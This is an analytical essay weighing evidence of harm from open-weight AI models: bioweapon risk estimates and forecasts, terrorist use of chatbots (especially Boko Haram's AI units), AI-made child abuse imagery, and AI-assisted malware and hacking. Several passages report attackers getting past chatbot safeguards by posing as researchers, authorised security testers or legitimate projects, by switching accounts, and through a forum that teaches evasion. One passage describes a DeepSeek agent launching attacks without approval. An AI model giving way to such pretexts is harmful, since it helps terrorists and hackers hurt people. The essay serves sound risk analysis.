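In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for helping amateurs with CBRN weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open models crossing that threshold would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than in a world with no such open models and strong safeguards on closed ones.

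Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 deaths a year on average, so reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. He mentions very deadly outcomes and the possibility that a first attack would inspire imitators, but he doesn't show how they affect the total. One reader asked where the 0.1% came from and thought it was too low.

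Greenblatt's estimate looks far higher than Righetti's 12,000 added deaths. Comparing averages would remove much of the gap, because the average in the simulations would be several times the median. Greenblatt still assumes deadlier but less likely pandemics than Righetti does.

Greenblatt thinks releasing such a model would do more harm than good if only these harms and the ordinary benefits of open weights are counted. He puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the benefits are that large. But he worries more about later AI systems escaping human control, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent a takeover, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

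He therefore advises people who share his main worry not to campaign against open releases at this level of capability. Open models are popular, so fighting them would lose political support, and he doubts that winning would set a useful precedent. He does not campaign for release either, because release would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He wants developers to filter virology out of the training data and to press for better screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this stage. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research, and probably also once they can do the same for bioweapons research.

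The best objection in the replies is that very few people attempt such attacks. The commenter cited a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers to invent ways for terrorists to do great damage cheaply. Readers suggested plenty that needed no biological weapon, yet terrorists hardly ever try to maximise damage in this way. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but replied that nobody can be confident the number is low enough to rule out a few slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to justify probabilities as small as his.

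That reply is valid but limited. Even with AI help, Righetti's figures imply only one successful release somewhere in the world every 15 to 20 years, so an estimate of thousands of deaths is compatible with attackers being extremely rare. The objection succeeds only if attackers are much rarer than that. Neither author has evidence that would distinguish one release in 15 years from one in 1,500 years.

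Another reply contains a stronger objection to Greenblatt's advice. The commenter had found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the dangerous ones closed. Greenblatt answered that some researchers used models with 70 billion parameters and would move to bigger ones, though he accepted that the benefit was uncertain. His conclusion requires the benefit to outweigh 100,000 deaths a year, but he never estimates how large the benefit is.

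### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

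The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Open models now outscore the average expert on that test. Most respondents did not expect AI to match a top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Later forecasts don't show the fivefold increase in risk that these answers imply has already happened. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters alongside the trial of novices, when the best models had already passed the virology test, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned how little the models had helped in the laboratory. The two surveys had different participants, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the most likely explanation is that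 the first group treated the test as a sign of practical ability, and that experts gave it less weight once a model had passed it. The 1.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk today.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the 77 initially put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

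Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a more alarming trial result would change the risk. If a repeat found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore little more than double the risk. The basic formula would give a fivefold increase if novices were the only source of danger, but the question also counted laboratory accidents, and trained specialists may need no help. If novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3, multiplying their share by five gives 0.5, and adding the unchanged 0.2 gives 0.7. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the risk.

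The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also took precautions. The abstract of the full study describes these precautions as safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary adds that developers would also have to keep the weights of frontier models closed. The 0.4 per cent estimate therefore assumes that there are no open models at the frontier. The survey question combined closed weights with protection against users who bypass safeguards, so their effects can't be separated.

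### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

A pre-mortem assumes that a disaster has happened and works back to the decisions that allowed it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, released by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. The method can identify choices worth changing, but because it assumes an attack happens, it doesn't estimate how likely one is.

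Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, interviewed Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper. Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. A cyberattack that injured nobody could qualify. The epidemic forecasts concern events on a very different scale, so the first major event by this definition could provide little evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

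Casper expects the cause to be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. This is the prediction most relevant to open weights, but it rules out very little. Only an attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after such an attack most people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. A prediction of whether open or closed models will be responsible first would be more useful to a government deciding which to regulate.

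The paper covers only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so it would not count a bombing or shooting that killed 50 people if AI helped only with planning. Such an attack might well happen before one the paper covers, because terrorists have killed 50 people with bombs and guns many times.

### Estimates without a base rate

Writing these estimates as formulas makes it easier to see that people who seem to disagree about the danger may be estimating different things.

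| Source | What it estimates | Annual chance without the AI advance | Annual chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | An epidemic from a lone attacker, with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Any epidemic that people cause, with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Any outbreak that people cause, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
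| Greenblatt | A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Not given | Somewhat more than 0.1 points higher |

How large the danger looks depends on whether it is expressed as a probability or as expected deaths. An increase in the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent means 1,200 more expected deaths a year if every epidemic kills the minimum of 100,000, and 30,000 more if the average epidemic kills 2.5 million.

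No formula can supply a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, for an event that has hardly ever happened. Suppose the true chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is 0.15 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 50 years without one is then about 93 per cent. That chance rises to over 99 per cent if the annual risk is ten times lower, and falls to 47 per cent if it is ten times higher. Fifty years without such an epidemic is therefore some evidence against the highest rate, but it barely distinguishes between the other two.

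In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts face a more basic difficulty because they cannot list all the catastrophes that need a probability. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. Both points apply to the estimates above, which all concern epidemics, largely because people have experience of pandemics. A total for deaths from open models would also have to include attacks that nobody has thought of.

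The lack of a base rate doesn't excuse governments from estimating the risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have no better record of attacks than anyone else, but they would have to turn their assumptions into prices, and a regulator could ask why two firms priced the same attack very differently.

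## Terrorist attacks and plots in which AI was used

Police and researchers have linked chatbots to a few bombings, stabbings and shootings, and former members of a Nigerian armed group have described using chatbots for routine military advice. Insurers asked to price hypothetical attacks could start from these cases. The attacks were conventional, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an epidemic, but they are the best evidence of what terrorists do with AI outside experiments.

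Four questions help in judging any such case. The first two are whether the attacker used AI and which model it was, including whether it ran on a company's servers (a hosted model) or on the attacker's own machine. Police can often answer these by examining a phone or laptop. The third is whether the model supplied something the attacker lacked. To answer it, police would have to compare the model's replies with what the attacker already knew or could easily have looked up. The fourth is whether the attack would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

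The last two questions are easy to confuse. A chatbot may explain something new to an attacker who might still have struck a week later without it, or it may give no technical help but encourage someone who would otherwise have given up. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism and is unrelated to the Chinese AI company, told DW that many discussions are about whether AI provides information a person couldn't get otherwise. His colleague Emily Klein sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but she thinks it can speed up radicalisation by validating grievances before any planning begins.

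### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. In north-east Nigeria, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her report on 10 July 2026. Until then, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), experts had relied mostly on traces in online forums and Telegram groups, and had concluded that such movements used AI largely for propaganda and recruitment.

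The former members named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives trained selected ISWAP commanders in person between 2023 and 2025, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. JAS members said they were trained through different jihadist contacts. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainers probably belonged to the wider Islamic State network.

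Both factions then set up units to put questions to the chatbots and turn the answers into advice for commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the units had five to 20 people. In an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions to the unit or a commander.

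The help they described ranged from vehicle repair to the design of explosives, and some of it is hard to separate from what the group did for itself. In *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report published by eNCA, a former ISWAP member explained how fighters crossed the trenches soldiers had dug around their positions. They had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, asked AI how to do it, and succeeded in an attack after repeated practice. The idea came from the film and the skill from practice, so the chatbot may have just reduced the number of failed jumps. Another man said that his group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and that it had learned from AI that 20 are sometimes enough, but those losses had already given the group a reason to change its tactics.

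Members more clearly gained information they lacked when they used the chatbots to identify captured military hardware and to fix weapons that didn't work. Someone with an unfamiliar weapon and no manual may well get that information faster from a chatbot than from a web search. Juelich told AFP that chatbots add to the internet by giving step-by-step instructions and letting users ask specific questions.

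The most serious claims came from former members who said that AI had helped them design new explosive devices and make existing ones more powerful. If they are right, the answer to the third question is yes, and the people who benefited were specialists, since the AI units included engineers, weapons experts and bomb-makers. Most uplift trials have tested students and other novices, so they provide little evidence about how much a model helps bomb-makers improve their devices.

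On the fourth question, Boko Haram's attacks would have continued without AI, because the insurgency began in 2009, long before these chatbots existed. ASIS International puts the deaths in the conflict at about 43,000. For a group like this, a more useful question is whether AI made the attacks deadlier or more frequent. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

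One passage in the report, as ASIS International quotes it, comes closer to such a claim. It says that parallel improvements in several areas, from recruitment to secure communication, enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That means the improvements had to be combined, but AI may not have been the only way to achieve them. A group with foreign trainers, experienced commanders and drones has other ways to improve. Three sceptics writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, concede that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but doubt that it changes the nature of terrorism, so they could accept most of this account.

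### How well the accounts can be checked

The study's evidence is mainly what former fighters remember and choose to tell. Some could have known about the AI units only at second hand, because ordinary fighters had no access to the tools. Their accounts also partly conflict. One former ISWAP commander said they had received answers on everything, while others said that the chatbots sometimes refused and that trained users found ways round the refusals. In Juelich's words, quoted by ADF Magazine, users got past "some safeguards". The claim that bombs became more powerful seems to rest on members' impressions, which are weak evidence of how much more powerful the bombs became or why.

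There are also reasons to believe the broad picture. The two factions are rivals that received their training through different contacts, yet former members of both described dedicated AI units. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she interviewed each person twice on average, which gave her some chance to go back over what they had said. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

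This evidence is weaker than a chat log would be. News coverage of the study doesn't mention any comparison with seized laptops or account records. The companies may hold account records, and a company that found the members' accounts could check what they asked, what the chatbot answered and how often it refused. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that the interviews were "not perfect" on their own but could become very valuable when combined with other intelligence. She proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share what they know.

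In the replies reported by the Washington Examiner, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed or disputed that Boko Haram had used its chatbot. OpenAI said that it prohibits terrorist activity, designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons, and can disable accounts and work with the police. Anthropic described its automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams, and said that no company could counter such threats alone.

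Companies also told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved since the period studied. That may be true, because most of the use took place in 2023 and 2024, and only one former member could speak about 2025. The study did not test whether the same methods still work. But members described disguising dangerous requests as legitimate projects, according to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*. This resembles the false claim to be a researcher that made models much more compliant in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Boko Haram's units could also try several chatbots, ask their trainers for help and switch accounts when a company blocked one.

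### Hosted chatbots and downloaded models

Everything the former members described suggests that the group used hosted chatbots. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and they worried about losing accounts, which someone running a downloaded model doesn't need. Two companies on the list, Meta and DeepSeek, also publish model weights, but Meta AI is Meta's own hosted assistant, and Chow refers to DeepSeek's chatbot. No published account of the study mentions anyone downloading weights.

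Neves and Emily Klein found supporters of extremist groups sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and exchanging links to their conversations with it. Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a technical forum of Islamic State supporters, where members taught one another how to get round chatbots' restrictions. People with a good model on their own computers, with its safeguards removed, would have less need to share subscriptions or get round restrictions.

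The study is therefore evidence that the safeguards on hosted chatbots failed against an organised group, but it provides no direct evidence of harm from publishing weights. It also weakens one argument against publication. Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, an open model adds less risk when used by a trained unit that can already get what it wants from an equally capable closed chatbot than when used by a lone amateur who gives up after a refusal.

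Boko Haram needed foreign trainers, several subscriptions and time to get around refusals, and a company could have cut off its accounts at any point. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would still eliminate most of these obstacles. If closed developers improve their safeguards, groups that now rely on hosted chatbots will have more reason to switch to such models. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if others neglect them, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one". This applies especially to open-weight models.

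Whether Boko Haram could switch to running models locally depends on hardware. Its members said they had benefited from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Even open-weight models that fit on consumer hardware lag only a short time behind the leading models, so a unit with money and engineers could probably now run one at least as capable as the chatbots those members praised. This is an inference about feasibility, and nobody has shown that any faction has tried it.

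Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, infers that training like Boko Haram's has probably reached other branches of the Islamic State, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its network. This is plausible, but the report's interviews concern only one country. DW reports that researchers also believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify its drones.

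### The tracker and its 70 deaths

Interviews take years to arrange, so most of what is known about other cases comes from news reports and criminal investigations. Tech Against Terrorism collects these in an incident tracker. The tracker documents more than 30 public cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, according to an announcement republished by the German crime-prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag (2026).

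A case is counted only if it is public and AI was used as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Using AI only to make propaganda would presumably not qualify. The rule covers more than terrorism, because mass violence need not have a political motive. It also leaves room for judgement about what counts as assistance. For example, a picture caption in DW's article on terrorism and AI is about the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California. He had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. Neither use would have helped him start a fire.

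The tracker's figure of 70 deaths is the total number of people killed in attacks where AI played some part, whether or not they would have been killed without it. To estimate how many deaths were due to AI, an analyst would multiply the deaths in each attack by the probability that they would not have happened without AI, and add up the results. If that probability were 5 per cent for every attack, AI would account for three or four of the 70 deaths, and if it were 50 per cent, AI would account for 35. A chatbot's bad advice could also make some attacks less deadly.

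Summaries of the evidence can easily lose this difference. Three days after Juelich's report came out, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, stated that chatbots had given extremist groups actionable information, "directly facilitating terrorist activities and resulting in deaths and material damage". Software wrote that summary, and according to a warning on the site, its contents should not be treated as the OECD's official view. Juelich's study, the most detailed available, had made no such claim about deaths.

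The total also depends on what counts as a case. Boko Haram's factions reportedly used AI before, during and after operations for a year or more. If the tracker counted every death in those operations as linked to AI, the total could easily be many times higher, without adding any evidence about what AI had caused.

The rise in recorded cases is hard to interpret. In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed an attack plan with the attacker. He said that the absence of attacks enabled by AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", as Nair reported for the website LADbible. In December, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) described a notable rise in incidents, and by July 2026 the tracker listed more than 30 incidents. Hall's count was narrower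 than the tracker's, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth.

Wider use of chatbots would increase the number of attackers who use AI, even if AI had no effect on violence. Suppose 100 people a year plan attacks and chatbots make no difference to any of them. If the share who consult a chatbot about their plans rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the number of attackers who used AI will rise from 10 to 40. To show that AI was increasing violence, a researcher would need to find more attacks, or deadlier ones, than would be expected without it.

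Evidence that armed groups use AI can take a long time to become public. According to the former members, Boko Haram had been using chatbots for more than a year when Hall made his remark, and the public did not learn of this for another year. The lack of known cases was therefore weak evidence that armed groups were not using AI.

### Seven attacks and plots

The table below applies the four questions to seven cases in which police, prosecutors, researchers or reporters have commented on the use of AI. "Unknown" means that there is too little public information to answer the question.

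| Case | Reported use of AI | Model and where it ran | Did it supply something the person lacked? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle crossbow plot, 2021 | Conversations about the plan | Replika, hosted | Perhaps encouragement | Unknown |
| Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, January 2025 | Questions about explosives | ChatGPT, hosted | Probably little | Probably |
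| Palm Springs clinic bombing, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Unnamed chat program, location unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pirkkala school stabbing, May 2025 | Help with a manifesto | ChatGPT, hosted | Probably not for the stabbing itself | Probably |
| Red Fort explosion, Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | ChatGPT, hosted | Unknown | Unknown |
| British Columbia school shooting, February 2026 | Violent activity on the chatbot | ChatGPT, hosted | Unknown | Unknown |
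| Alleged school plot, Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged help with planning | Unknown | Unknown | No attack took place |

Hall counted only one case, the Windsor Castle plot. Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to the castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing his plan with a chatbot on the companion app Replika. He needed no technical advice to carry a crossbow, so if the chatbot contributed to the plot, it did so by strengthening his intent.

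Las Vegas police said the man who set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably knew more about weapons than most people who ask such questions. The case shows that a hosted chatbot answered at least some of an attacker's questions, but it is weak evidence that he depended on the answers.

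According to a federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the Palm Springs bomber researched explosives with an AI chat program, and that man supplied him with chemicals. The public record doesn't show whether the AI research added anything to what the two men already knew.

DW reports that the 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A better manifesto may win an attacker more attention and perhaps imitators, but it doesn't make a stabbing easier to carry out. ChatGPT may have influenced the 16-year-old in other ways.

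The Delhi case appears the most worrying of the seven because it combines an organised group, a question about bombs and a deadly explosion. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack at the Red Fort. A picture caption in the same article makes the stronger claim that the attack received AI assistance. But the cell could have done this research without learning anything useful, and establishing whether ChatGPT helped would require comparing the chat logs with the bomb.

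British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by the 18-year-old who carried out the school shooting there. Unlike the other complaints, this one doesn't depend on the chatbot having helped the attacker. It could arise only with a hosted model, whose developer can see what users write.

Less is known about the Montreal case than the others. Police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and said he "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack". The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, opens *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* with this case and notes that its details are still concealed. DW points out that security agencies often don't release the information that would show how a suspect used AI.

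None of the seven cases involved a CBRN weapon. Boko Haram's use of AI has also remained conventional, according to HSToday, although some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. The cases therefore don't directly test the scenarios that dominate the biological risk models. They suggest that developers who concentrate on CBRN weapons may overlook the help that terrorists have sought so far.

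None of the seven cases here is confirmed to have involved an attacker running an open-weight model locally. In five, the reported model was hosted, and in the other two the authorities have not publicly identified it. Five cases are too few to show that local use is rare. If a fifth of attackers who used AI ran it on their own machines, there would still be about a 33 per cent chance that all five cases involved hosted models. That calculation assumes that both kinds of use are equally likely to be discovered, but hosted use is probably easier to find, because investigators can ask a company for records even when a suspect has wiped his devices.

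## Crimes in which open models were used

Most of the attackers in those seven cases used a chatbot that ran on a company's servers. People who make sexual abuse images of children tend to avoid such services, and making these images is the best-documented harm from open models.

### Sexual abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for these offenders. The foundation is a British charity that works to get abuse imagery taken down and has legal permission to view it. Its analysts also read dark-web forums, where offenders advise one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because a company could trace what they do. Some forums ban users who try such services. A model run on an offender's own computer leaves no record with a company and has no effective moderation.

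Published weights also let offenders retrain a model. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. This part of the harm depends most clearly on open weights, since users of a closed image service can't download the model and alter it unobserved.

Faked images are older than these models. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, trace the misuse back to face-swapping tools. They cite the view of Europol, the EU's police agency, that the open-source image generators of 2021 and 2022 brought a marked change because people without technical skill could misuse them too. This is in effect a claim about marginal risk, and it agrees with what Kapoor and colleagues concluded about sexual images of adults.

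The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 14 per cent. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Of the AI-made videos, 65 per cent fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of videos made without AI.

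Still images then rose steeply. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025 (a slightly lower count for that year than the one above). The 40 per cent in the headline compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was 2.8 times that of 2025. It was about 1.8 times that of 2024, which is probably the fairer comparison because 2025 was a low year for still images.

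These figures count only what analysts found. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, an average of 16 each, so a few large collections could change the total substantially. The number of items is also a poor guide to the number of children harmed, because some creators produce large sets showing the same child, according to the Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The same paper reports that AI images made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 images the Foundation counted in 2025.

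The foundation doesn't record which model made each item, so nobody can calculate what share of the 3,443 videos came from open models. There is credible evidence that offenders used them, however. The foundation's analysts saw offenders start using the open-source video models released in 2025 immediately, and the foundation suggests that these models may have contributed to the rise in videos.

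Reports from victims have also risen. British children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them made 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and a child who finds one usually cannot tell what produced it.

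The evidence is better for these crimes than for terrorism, partly because few steps separate the model from the harm. Someone who generates an abuse image of a real child has already wronged that child, and analysts can find the image if it circulates.

### Laws against the models themselves

Lawmakers have moved to make possessing certain models a crime, which they haven't tried for biology or hacking. A British bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to generate such images. In March 2026 it was before the House of Lords, and the foundation expected it to become law within weeks. A possession offence can apply to a copy on somebody's laptop, which the original model's developer can do nothing about. The bill leaves general-purpose image models legal, although offenders build their custom versions from them.

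Britain also plans to let approved bodies, including the foundation, test whether models can produce this material. Until then, testers risk breaking the law. Companies still have no legal duty to run such tests before release or to share the results.

Laws elsewhere have more gaps. AI-made abuse imagery is not illegal in every EU country. A proposed directive would criminalise it across the union, along with models designed to make it, but in March governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating. The Internet Watch Foundation returned to the subject in October in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*. In the United States, no federal law explicitly bans models designed to make abuse imagery. Prosecutors can charge people who produce the images, but one district court has ruled that the constitution may protect private possession of AI-made ones.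 Cases in which a person generates images on a home computer and shows them to nobody are the hardest to prosecute under American law and the hardest to detect.

### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Discussions of open models and hacking often cite two pieces of malicious software from the summer of 2025. One was used in a real attack and accessed an open model through someone else's servers. The other ran an open model locally and turned out not to be a crime.

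SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (July 2025), a notice from Ukraine's state communications security service, described emails sent to government bodies from a hijacked account by someone posing as a ministry official. The attachment contained a program that the country's cyber emergency team named LAMEHUG. On an infected computer, LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands for collecting system details and finding documents, then sent what it found to the attackers. The team linked the campaign "with moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control.

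Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identifies the model LAMEHUG used as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. LAMEHUG queried it through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens. Google's analysts, who call the program PROMPTSTEAL, had never seen malware query a language model during a live operation.

The first two of the four questions for reading a case have clear answers for LAMEHUG. The attackers used AI, and the model was an open one running on a hosted service. On the third question, the model seems to have contributed very little, because the commands were routine and whoever wrote the rest of the program could have written them too. The most likely advantage of using a model is that commands written afresh each time are harder for antivirus software to recognise. Google describes other malware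 that uses AI to disguise its own code. Even without that advantage, the attack on Ukraine would probably have gone ahead with fixed commands.

LAMEHUG depended on an outside service, which could have cut it off by cancelling its access tokens. It therefore did not exploit the property of open models that worries people most, which is that no provider can cut off a downloaded copy. To use Qwen that way, the attackers would have needed a machine able to run it.

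PromptLock used a local copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write malicious scripts as it ran. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025, calling it the first known ransomware powered by AI. Within days, researchers at New York University explained that it was a prototype they had built for a study, and by November Google's analysts listed it as an experimental proof of concept. PromptLock had no known victims, so it belongs with the simulated attacks as evidence of what is possible, although early headlines encouraged people to count it as a crime.

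Google's list of AI-related malware for 2025 contained five programs, three of which analysts had seen in real operations. LAMEHUG was the only one of the three for which the list names an open model. Another stole login details with the help of AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, and the third contained text meant to mislead AI security software. One of the other two, an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX, used Google's closed model Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts behind it.

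### Intruders with DeepSeek

By 2026 the evidence had moved on from single programs to whole intrusions, and the open models that investigators name most often are DeepSeek's.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave a DeepSeek model instructions over the messaging app Telegram. The model ran inside an agent framework, the software that connects it to its tools. It looked for vulnerable targets, gathered attack tools and launched attacks without waiting for approval, but the confirmed damage came from attacks that the hacker carried out by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes the team's report of 30 July, in which senior director Andy Piazza said that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the hacker's campaigns. His statement and the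 finding about damage can both be true, because the model could search far more systems than one person could.

Four other groups had more success. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED article on research by the security company CrowdStrike into attacks between May and August 2026. The groups worked in different languages and varied widely in skill. One compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. Even the two less skilled groups, which operated in Russian and Indonesian, broke into several targets.

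These groups mostly used versions of Claude, but also used DeepSeek's models. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Like Boko Haram's use of chatbots, these cases are better evidence that safeguards are weak than that removing them is dangerous.

Deepwatch, another security company, reports a similar mix of models in a campaign that it attributes to suspected Chinese state hackers. The hackers used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code for issuing commands, and attacked government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. V4-Pro had been one of the weaker performers on AISI's simulated company network. Attackers are evidently willing to use a model without the best score, and V4-Pro's low price may matter more to them.

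Marginal risk is hard to measure when a group used both open and closed models. If the group already has working access to Claude, the open model may add only cheaper computing or a backup for when an account is blocked, or it may do the tasks that Claude refuses. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need to know which model performed each step and what the group did when one of them was unavailable.

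*China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop advanced malware. This increase is consistent with substantial uplift, and AI would probably save the most time on routine work. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The groups may have gained staff or new orders, and their attacks may have become easier to spot. A comparison with similar groups that adopted AI later would be much stronger evidence.

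### Tools mistaken for models

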